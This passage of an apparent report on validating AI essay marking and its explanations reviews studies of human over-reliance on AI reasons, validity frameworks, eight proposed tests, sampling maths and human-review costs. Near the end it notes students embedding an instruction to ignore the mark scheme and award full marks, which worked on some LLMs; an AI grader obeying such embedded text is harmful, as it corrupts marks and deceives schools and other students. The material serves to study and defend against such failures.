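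Each participant judged 20 examples without AI, 20 with GPT-4's verdict, and 20 with the verdict and its written reasons. There were also two conditions with highlighted phrases. The researchers picked examples so that the AI was right in 16 of every 20. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI. The rows without AI show how often their answers matched when they hadn't seen the AI's.

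| Participants | What they saw | Agreed with AI when it was right | Agreed with AI when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors | No AI | 74.9% | 51.6% | 69.6% |
| Tutors | Verdict | 79.4% | 66.0% | 70.3% |
| Tutors | Verdict and reasons | 84.4% | 75.0% | 72.6% |
| Others | No AI | 77.7% | 53.6% | 71.4% |
| Others | Verdict | 86.6% | 75.5% | 74.2% |
| Others | Verdict and reasons | 88.5% | 79.7% | 74.8% |

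Written reasons made tutors agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Agreement rose by 5 percentage points when the AI's verdict was right and by 9 points when it was wrong, so the reasons persuaded tutors without helping them tell good advice from bad. Highlighted phrases had no significant effect on agreement in either case.

Accuracy still went up slightly, though not significantly, because the AI was right four times as often as it was wrong. With a less accurate AI, the same change in behaviour would have lowered it. If *p* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, the effect of the reasons on tutors' accuracy, in percentage points, is:

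$$5.0\,p-9.0\,(1-p)$$

At *p* = 0.8, this gives a gain of 2.2 points, close to the gain in the table. The gain reaches zero when *p* is about 0.64, and below that the reasons do harm. For the other participants, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.69. These thresholds are rough, because they rest on small differences and assume that people would trust a worse AI just as much. But an AI could easily fall below them on essays, judging by how often the LLMs in the OpRaise study disagreed with the examiners.

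No group did as well as the AI alone, which was right 80% of the time. Tutors often overruled it when it was right. The other participants scored higher overall only because they followed the AI more and it was usually right. They were worse at catching its errors, so the result doesn't show that schools should prefer inexperienced reviewers.

The study probably made the AI seem somewhat more trustworthy than a real tool would. Chen and colleagues made sure that its first five suggestions were correct, so that participants wouldn't lose confidence in it. A teacher whose new marking tool gets its second essay badly wrong may react very differently. Models newer than GPT-4 might be right more often. People who follow the AI would then be more accurate overall, but they could still miss its remaining errors.

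Tutors spent an average of 10.3 seconds on each example when they saw the AI's verdict and reasons, compared with 5.9 seconds when they saw only the verdict and 6.7 seconds without any AI. A few extra seconds hardly matter for one comment about praise, but reading ten paragraphs about an essay, one for each criterion, could take longer than some teachers now spend on the essay itself.

### A prototype that asks for confirmation

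Keulemans, Meller and colleagues, in *The X-AIssessment Assistant*, tried to design a tool to help university staff judge an AI's marks. In their prototype, GPT-4o marks an essay on each criterion and explains each mark, with references to the course materials. A graph shows how certain each mark is, and a quality report compares the AI's past marks with human ones. Staff must accept or edit every mark before they can finish.

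Seven teaching assistants tried the prototype in a design session. Four worried about the workload, because the short explanations for each criterion added up to a lot of reading. Three thought the AI would save time on form, such as language and reference style, and one said, "You can almost blindly accept it."

The quality report showed that the AI agreed with human markers less on language than on content, but the assistants still preferred to rely on it for language after the researchers told them this. They may have thought that mistakes in language matter less, or found it hard to believe that software could be worse at grammar than at judging an argument.

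The session had only seven participants, all from educational sciences, so it can't show how common this is. But it illustrates a limit of the accept button. The researchers included the button to discourage people from accepting marks uncritically, yet someone who has decided to accept language marks blindly can easily click it for each one.

One assistant suggested changing the order, so that "it's not the AI first, it's the teacher first." Research in medicine supports this. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view, and physicians deferred especially strongly when an LLM's explanation came first. Keulemans and colleagues are considering a version that shows the AI's mark, which the teacher can hide, next to the teacher's own.

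If Amira's teacher marked her essay first and gave it 15, the teacher would have a reason to question the AI's 12, which might have seemed right if the teacher had seen it first, along with its reasonable comment about comparing causes. But the teacher would then have to mark every essay in full, so the school would gain a second opinion but save little time.

### What could carry over to real decisions

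Students' preference for plain language over lists of technical measures would probably hold in a real course, since "StdTimeBetweenSessions" would be just as hard to understand there. It is less likely that students who like an explanation in an experiment would accept it as the basis for a grade. Some students in *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) thought an automated grader was fine for practice but wanted a person to check its marks on real assignments. One wrote that it "can be useful for providing feedback, but should not be relied upon". Course staff already checked the marks of a similar system during exams, so the students may have been asking for what they were used to. Still, a study of preferences with nothing at stake can't capture the distinction they drew between practice and real assignments.

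Teachers made a similar distinction in the classroom pilot described in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*. They valued the AI's written feedback but distrusted its scores. High satisfaction with a tool's comments on drafts therefore shouldn't count as support for using it to decide final marks.

The simulated gains in iLLuMinaTE are changes in what a model predicts when student records are altered. They don't measure learning, so they can't carry over to real students. Even a perfect replication with a million participants would measure only those predictions.

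Teachers' tendency to follow a suggested mark is more likely to appear in real marking. The teachers in Greece could work out the fair mark by counting to five, and many still failed to give it. They seem unlikely to resist a wrong mark better on a long essay, where they would have to find the error themselves. The size of the effect is less certain. A teacher who would have to defend the mark to a parent might check it more carefully, while one marking the eightieth script at night might not check it at all. Over a year of seeing marks from the same tool, teachers might learn where it goes wrong, or they might stop checking after a few weeks without an obvious mistake.

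The extra time people spent reading reasons may not carry over to real teaching. Participants in an experiment read what researchers give them, but teachers with a deadline can skip it. The teachers who sent most AI feedback drafts unchanged were working with real students, and they may not have read every draft. An unread rationale can't persuade a teacher or alert them to an error, but the teacher will still be recorded as having approved the mark.

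*AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes* reports a randomised trial in undergraduate courses in 2023 and 2024. The AI's grades and feedback on short answers were generally close to the instructors', with tiny average differences. This is useful evidence about the AI's marks on average, but it doesn't show whether an instructor who read the AI's reasons for a wrong mark would have corrected it.

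## What validation is needed before explanations are used in real decisions?

Validating an explanation means gathering evidence that it is good enough for how people will use it. Testing specialists have long done this for marks. They build a validity argument, a reasoned case that a mark supports the decisions people base on it, and look for evidence for and against each step.

Williamson reproduces an argument of this kind that Shaw and Crisp developed for traditional exams. Applied to Amira's history exam, it has five steps. The questions must get students to explain historical causes, and the marks must reflect how well they do it. The exam must cover enough of the course. Its results must indicate how good students are at history more generally, and how they would cope with a more advanced course. One weak step can spoil the argument, so perfect marking wouldn't help if the questions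 asked only for dates.

An explanation needs its own validity argument, which depends on how the explanation will be used. Suppose Amira's school gives her the rationale for her mark of 12 so that she can decide whether to appeal. The school would have to show that the rationale is true, that the missing comparison lowered her mark, that the mark scheme rewards comparison, and that students can use such rationales to spot wrong marks. The argument fails at the second step, because it was her spelling that lowered her mark. If the school offered the rationale only as advice for her next essay, it wouldn't need to show what lowered her mark. A vendor's claim that its explanations are "validated" therefore means little unless it specifies the use.

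### Why agreement with human marks is not enough

According to guidance Williamson cites, agreement with human marks is the most important evidence that automated marks measure the right thing, and often the only evidence anyone provides. But a system can agree with examiners for the wrong reasons. If most students who spell badly also argue badly, a system that counts spelling errors will agree with examiners about most of them, but it will misjudge students like Amira, who argue well and spell badly.

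How much agreement proves depends on what the system is supposed to do. Williamson quotes four possible relations between automated and human scores from a 2013 paper by another researcher of the same name:

- **Prediction:** The system predicts the mark a person would have given, by any method that works.
- **Complement:** The system judges some aspects of the work better than people do, and other aspects worse.
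- **Replication:** The system does exactly what human markers do, including their mistakes.
- **Improvement:** The system represents the construct better than human markers do, without their faults.

Agreement alone can support only the first claim. On that evidence, Amira could honestly be told only that an examiner would probably have given her 12, not that she got 12 because she didn't compare the causes. A vendor that claims its AI marks better than people needs other evidence, because a better marker should sometimes disagree with them. For example, a panel of senior examiners could judge the disputed essays without knowing which mark came from the AI.

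Some measures of agreement also miss large differences in marks. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLMs score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The LLMs ranked the essays about equally well (their scores had correlations of 0.47 to 0.56 with human scores), but the harshest and most lenient LLMs were 219 points apart on average. Correlation doesn't measure this kind of difference, because taking 200 points off every essay leaves the order of the essays unchanged.

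Testing organisations therefore use several measures together. According to ETS, which runs the GRE and TOEFL, common criteria are:

- a correlation or weighted kappa with human scores of at least 0.70
- agreement less than 0.10 below the agreement between two people
- a difference in average scores of less than 0.15 standard deviations.

If marks have a standard deviation of 10, the last criterion allows an average difference of up to 1.5 marks. A system that counts spelling could still meet all three criteria. The criteria apply only to scores, and nobody seems to have agreed on equivalents for explanations.

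### What generative AI adds to the list

*Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2025) compares the evidence needed for scores from people, older scoring engines and generative AI, and its list for generative AI is the longest. An exam body should document why it chose a particular LLM, how it worded the prompt and which examples it included. It should score the same responses repeatedly over time and report how any variation affects the reliability of students' results. It should also find out what data the LLM was trained on and how it performs on established measures of fairness.

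Repeated scoring is necessary even when the model's randomness setting is zero. In a test by Casabianca and colleagues, GPT-4's scores still varied at that setting, although a fine-tuned Llama model's were perfectly consistent.

They also want experts to evaluate the LLM's written reasoning and compare it with experts' notes on the same responses. This would expose an LLM that praised long words when the test was meant to measure argument, but it wouldn't show that the reasoning produced the score.

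Casabianca and colleagues also had GPT-4 score essays from three tests. The table compares GPT-4 and e-rater, an older scoring engine, on their agreement with human raters, measured by weighted kappa.

| Test | GPT-4 | e-rater |
|---|---|---|
| GRE | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Praxis Core (for trainee teachers) | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| TOEFL | 0.55 | 0.60 |

GPT-4 looks much better in another comparison from the same study. On the TOEFL essays scored by two people, GPT-4's scores correlated at 0.79 with the second person's, while the two people's scores correlated at only 0.70. These figures come from fewer than 246 essays, so they would be weak support if a vendor used them to claim that GPT-4 agrees with people better than they agree with each other. The researchers concluded that the evidence was too weak to report GPT-4's scores to candidates unless the exam body combined them with scores from e-rater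 or people. Newer models may do better, but they would need the same evidence.

### Four responses to opacity

Williamson discusses four ways for an exam body to deal with the opacity of LLMs, and all of them cost something.

The exam body can avoid opaque systems or limit what they do. For example, a neural network might detect whether an essay compares causes, and a simple formula could then turn such features into a mark. The formula would be easy to explain, but someone would still have to check how the network recognises a comparison. The exam body would lose much of the convenience of an LLM that can mark any new question from a prompt, but it might not lose accuracy. Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck (2026) say in *XAI as Compliance and Design Strategy for Automated Grading Systems* that simpler, interpretable models tend to do worse on essays, yet e-rater, which uses expert-designed features,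 beat GPT-4 on all three tests.

Another option is to accept a partial explanation. Ferrara and Qunbar, whom Williamson cites, would consider scores valid if "significant portions" of the system's features were explainable and relevant, and if the scores were at least as accurate as human ones. This standard is achievable, but nobody has settled how much counts as significant. Suppose explainable features account for 90% of the variation in marks. The other 10% could be harmless noise, or it could mainly affect students who write in a dialect. A student who failed because of the unexplained part would not learn why from an explanation of the rest.

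The exam body can also use explainers such as SHAP to investigate marks the system has already given, and ask subject experts whether the words that influenced those marks are relevant to what the exam is meant to measure. This is the only one of the first three options that suits an LLM not trained on marked answers. But explainers can be wrong about the model. They also need real answers to work on, so the exam body would have to pre-test its questions to get evidence before results day. That is a problem in England, where exam boards rarely pre-test or reuse questions.

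Finally, the exam body can redesign the assessment and the scoring together. Experts would decide in advance what counts as evidence of a skill, which tasks would elicit that evidence and which features the system may use. A history exam might ask for causes, evidence and a comparison in separate boxes and score each one. The explanation would then follow from the design, but the exam would test something different, because a student who fills in a box labelled "comparison" hasn't shown that she would have thought to compare the causes herself.

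### Eight tests for an explanation

These frameworks mainly cover scores. No regulator seems to have published an equivalent for explanations, so the tests in the table draw on both the scoring frameworks and the experiments on explanations. The stopping rules are suggestions. A school should set numerical thresholds for them before it sees any results, because it may be tempted to excuse poor results after paying for a tool.

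| Test | Failure it detects | What it misses | Result that should stop deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy:** check each claim against the work, the mark scheme and the student's record | Invented evidence, misread answers, wrong criteria | Influences the explanation leaves out | The rate of serious errors could plausibly exceed the agreed limit |
| **Faithfulness:** change the factors the explanation cites, and some it doesn't, then rerun the system | Reasons that didn't affect the decision, and hidden penalties | Influences nobody thought to test | The cited reasons predict changes in marks no better than generic ones, or an irrelevant factor changes grades |
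| **Stability:** run the same work many times | Marks and reasons that depend on chance | Errors the system makes every time | Reruns often cross a grade boundary or give a different main reason |
| **Group fairness:** vary details about the student, and compare errors on real work by different groups | Unequal marks, advice or error rates | Groups with too few students to compare | A group gets lower marks or worse advice that the work doesn't justify |
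| **Expert review:** have teachers judge explanations without knowing who wrote them | Unsound advice and important omissions | Unfaithful reasons and rare errors | Teachers find serious faults more often than in explanations by teachers |
| **Calibrated reliance:** have staff judge right and wrong marks, with and without explanations | Explanations that make wrong marks convincing | How staff behave under a real workload | Staff catch fewer wrong marks with explanations than without |
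| **Supervised pilot:** use the system on real work while people still make the decisions | Technical faults, unusual answers, staff who stop reading | Rare errors and problems that develop slowly | People can't catch serious errors before they affect students |
| **Monitoring and appeal:** recheck random cases and investigate complaints after launch | New faults and faults the earlier tests missed | Errors that neither the sample nor a complaint brings up | Marks or reasons shift without explanation, or successful appeals have a common cause |

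A school should run the tests roughly in this order, so that a system with obvious faults never reaches real students. Passing one test can't make up for failing another, so an accurate and popular explanation that hides a penalty for spelling should still be rejected.

Faithfulness tests should do more than delete whatever the explanation cites. Ofqual requires marking to take account of all the admissible evidence, and Williamson points out that an AI could ignore the second half of an answer without anyone knowing. Testers could replace the second halves of strong essays with weak paragraphs. If the marks hardly changed, the system would be breaking Ofqual's rule, even if its comments on the first half were excellent.

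A fairness test is needed even when students' names are removed. Williamson cites a study by Johnson and Zhang in which GPT-4o was better at predicting a writer's ethnicity from an essay than at predicting the essay's score. The researchers couldn't determine which aspects of the writing were responsible.

The stopping rule for calibrated reliance is so demanding that the written reasons in the tutoring experiment would fail it. Overall accuracy rose slightly, but the reasons led tutors to accept more of the AI's wrong verdicts. A tool with that result could still be worth using without the explanations.

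A pilot can also run in stages. LanguageCert, an English exam body, began validating its automated writing scorer by comparing automated and human scores for 2,394 candidates to see whether the results justified moving to the next phase. A school could likewise show explanations first to staff, then to students on practice work, and only then to students receiving marks that count.

Appeals work only if the school has kept the evidence. Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck recommend linking each decision to the version of the model that made it, and they warn that LIME can give a student a different explanation if she asks again about the same grade. The school should therefore save the original explanation, the prompt and the model version. An explanation written after a student complains might leave out the mistake she complained about.

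Appeals are poor evidence of how often a system is wrong. Texas school districts argued in court that human rescoring had raised many of the automated scores they challenged. According to the News-Journal, an appeals court wasn't persuaded, partly because written answers don't have precise scores. A second human might also have changed many scores given by a first. To distinguish the system's errors from ordinary disagreement between human scorers, the state would need a random sample of answers that several people had scored independently.

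### How many explanations should people check?

Suppose an exam body plans to issue 100,000 explanations. It checks 300 of them at random and finds no errors that could change a mark or mislead a student about whether to appeal. The true rate of such errors could still be about 1%, or 1,000 faulty explanations.

If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* explanations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still consistent with a clean sample, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

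$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a check of 300 explanations finds no serious errors, the limit *p* is about 1%. A single serious error would raise it to about 1.6%. To lower it to 0.1%, or 100 faulty explanations, the exam body would need to check about 3,000 and find no serious errors. At ten minutes per check, 300 checks take 50 hours and 3,000 take 500.

The calculation assumes that the checkers catch every error. If they catch only three-quarters, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.3% even when they find no errors in a sample of 300. The estimate is also much less precise for small groups. If 30 of the 300 students are English learners, the error rate for that group could be almost 10%, so the exam body should take a larger sample from any group it has reason to worry about.

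A sample can easily miss a rare fault. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that a technical problem with AI scoring gave the wrong score to about 1,400 of 750,000 state test essays in Massachusetts, or roughly 0.19%. A random sample of 300 essays would have had a 57% chance of including none of the wrongly scored ones.

The state checked far more than that, having people rescore 10% of the essays. If these were a random sample, they should have included about 140 of the essays with wrong scores. Yet the state learned of the problem after a teacher in Lowell noticed that some scores didn't match the essays. An assistant superintendent thought one essay that had scored zero out of seven deserved a six.

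The article doesn't explain why the 10% check didn't alert anyone to the problem. People may have been looking at overall agreement. Even if all 1,400 scores had been six points too low, the state average would have dropped by only about 0.01 points. Monitors should therefore follow up on every very large disagreement. Massachusetts also gave schools preliminary results and time to report problems, which is why the teacher's discovery led to corrections.

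### More evidence for higher stakes

According to guidance Williamson cites, the evidence needed depends partly on how much the AI's mark contributes to the final result. If an AI wrongly deducts five marks from a 20-mark essay, the student's final grade falls by 2.5 percentage points if the essay counts for a tenth of the grade, and by 25 points if it is the whole assessment.

For comments on drafts that don't affect a grade, a school could reasonably start with tests of accuracy and group fairness and an expert review, then run a small pilot. Faithfulness matters less when there is no decision to explain. A serious error rate of up to 1% might be acceptable if students can ask their teacher about a strange comment the next day.

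Ben's at-risk flag needs more validation because it makes a prediction about him. If it only prompts a friendly email, the college should also check how often the flags are right and whether the text matches the factors the model used. If the flag could keep him off a course, the college should run all eight tests and have a person make the decision.

Exam marks also need all eight, with much larger samples and a limit closer to 0.1%. If the AI is to be the sole marker, where the rules allow that, someone other than the vendor should repeat the main tests. The exam body should also be able to mark and explain the work itself if it has to switch the AI off. Williamson warns that replacing examiners could leave fewer people with the expertise to do that.

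### When to test again

Evidence about one version of a system may not apply to the next. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and essay scores shifted in all five, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. A school that changed versions between two year groups could have concluded that its students had become much worse at writing. Adjusting the scores to match human marks on a set of essays removed almost all of this false decline, but it didn't remove the differences between the models' scores for individual essays.

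Rescoring the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts, and detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays. This check takes little work, and schools may not be able to choose when they need it. One of the 12 models became unavailable during the study because its provider retired it. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. The tested models also all ran on one company's platform, so some of the shifts may have come from the surrounding software, though the effect on a school's marks would be the same.

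Checking only the average score can be misleading. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared how old and new versions of three LLMs scored machine learning research proposals. The new version of one, Mistral Small, was more lenient on average, and 59% of the proposals in its top 30% changed. Some of that turnover may be due to tie-breaking, because 93% of the scores were identical. Still, correcting the average barely reduced disagreements over individual proposals.

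Marks can also stay the same while the explanations change. A new version might penalise spelling as much as before but no longer mention it in its explanations. The fixed set of essays should therefore include altered copies, such as a copy with the spelling corrected, so that testers can repeat the faithfulness test as well as the marking.

Rewording the prompt can have similar effects. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the scoring instructions, the order of the LLMs from harshest to most lenient stayed much the same in Portuguese (0.89, where 1 means an identical order) but changed considerably in English (0.56).

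A system needs to be validated again for each new task, because one that explains essays on the Weimar Republic well may still misread a question about a propaganda poster. Williamson cites Schneider and colleagues, who recommend checking an automated marker on every new exam and admit that this greatly reduces the benefit of using one. If a system had performed consistently on many similar questions, a smaller check might be enough.

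A change in the student population can make automated scoring less accurate even if the software and questions stay the same. Casabianca and colleagues warn that a system fine-tuned on one population, such as essays mainly by native Spanish speakers, may do worse on another. They suggest rescoring the same responses in each exam period. If those scores hold steady but this year's average falls, the students or the questions have probably changed, rather than the model.

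Students may also change how they write once they know an AI will mark their work. Some might pad their essays, and others might add an instruction to ignore the mark scheme and give full marks. Casabianca and colleagues found that such instructions worked on some LLMs. A trial in which students expect a human reader won't show how often they would try this with an AI.

Systems that learn continuously are especially hard to validate. *CHiL(L)Grader* (2026) describes a short-answer grader that sends uncertain cases to people and learns from their corrections. The corrections should improve it, but each update creates a new version to validate. A school could collect the corrections, update the grader once a term and run the checks then.

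A school doesn't need to run all eight tests after every change. After a small update, it could rerun the fixed set and read a fresh sample of explanations, and run more tests only if it found a difference. It would need to repeat the reliance test if the explanations became longer or more persuasive.

### Does human review cancel the savings?

If teachers must read every essay to check the AI, there may be little point in using it. Williamson sees no efficiency gain in having people review every AI mark, and warns that they may follow the AI's mark or review it uncritically.

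If an exam has 100,000 essays and each takes six minutes to mark, marking them all by hand takes 10,000 hours. If a proper review of the AI's mark and explanation takes five minutes, reviewing every essay takes about 8,300 hours, and the exam body still has to pay for the AI and its validation. Cutting the review to one minute would leave too little time for anyone to read and judge an essay.

A cheaper design sends only some of the work to people. In New Jersey, the company that runs the state tests assumed that 25% of responses would go to human scorers, according to GovTech's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*. The system flags unusual or borderline answers. At that rate, people would mark 25,000 of the 100,000 essays in the example, which would take 2,500 hours, but nobody would read the other 75,000.

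This works only if the system can identify which answers it is likely to get wrong. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* found that the state's engine did perform badly on the answers it sent to people when its confidence was low, so the routing was picking out hard cases. But neither state's engine is generative AI.

LLMs seem to be worse at this. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested seven LLMs on science answers, using the models' stated confidence and two other measures. Across stated confidence and one of the other measures, 86% of the values were above 0.8, but the models were right only about three-quarters of the time. The researchers then calculated what share of answers an LLM could grade alone, leaving the rest to people, if no more than 10% of its grades could be wrong. Using stated confidence, the larger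 models averaged 31% on one set of short answers, 17% on another, and 4% on long chemistry answers. These are open models, and the best current models may do better, but a 10% error rate would be far too high for an exam.

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that reviewers should choose which cases to check by considering how likely an error is, how much harm it would do, whether they could fix it and how long the check would take. An essay with a 10% chance of a wrong mark may deserve attention before one with a 20% chance if the first is on the pass mark and the second is safely above it. But selective review means that different students get different treatment. Williamson warns that people and AI would in practice apply slightly different criteria, so the exam body would have to check that no group of students loses out.

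Checking a random sample is cheaper still, but the exam body has to decide beforehand what it will do if it finds a bad mark. If it knows what caused the error, it can re-mark the affected answers. If it doesn't, Williamson asks whether people would have to re-mark everything. An exam body that couldn't afford that would be relying on never finding an error it couldn't explain.

The safest option is to let people mark first and use the AI as a second check. In *Ofqual boss*, an article for the education magazine Tes, Ofqual's chief regulator, Bauckham (2026), says that AI is promising for quality assurance and for training markers, but nowhere near ready to take over high-stakes marking. Examiners would mark without seeing the AI's mark, so it couldn't influence them. If the two marks differed a lot, a senior examiner would read the essay, ideally before seeing either mark or the AI's reasons.

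This design relies much less on the AI's explanation, because a person decides the mark and can give the reasons for it. An unfaithful rationale might waste a senior examiner's time, but it wouldn't go to the student as the reason for her grade. Errors that both the examiner and the AI make would still go uncaught, and the exam body would have to check whether the AI flagged some groups of students more than others.

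It would add to marking time, though. If 10% of the essays needed another reading, the total would rise from 10,000 hours to 11,000. It would save time only for an exam body that would otherwise have two people mark every essay, which would take 20,000 hours. For most exams in England, where a second marker sees few scripts, it would improve the marking but take longer.

An exam body could also have people write explanations only for students who ask. An examiner would mark the essay again without seeing the first mark, then explain the new mark. If 2% of the 100,000 candidates asked and each case took 15 minutes, this would take 500 hours. Some students who deserved a higher mark would never ask, so the exam body should also re-mark a random sample of the other students' essays.
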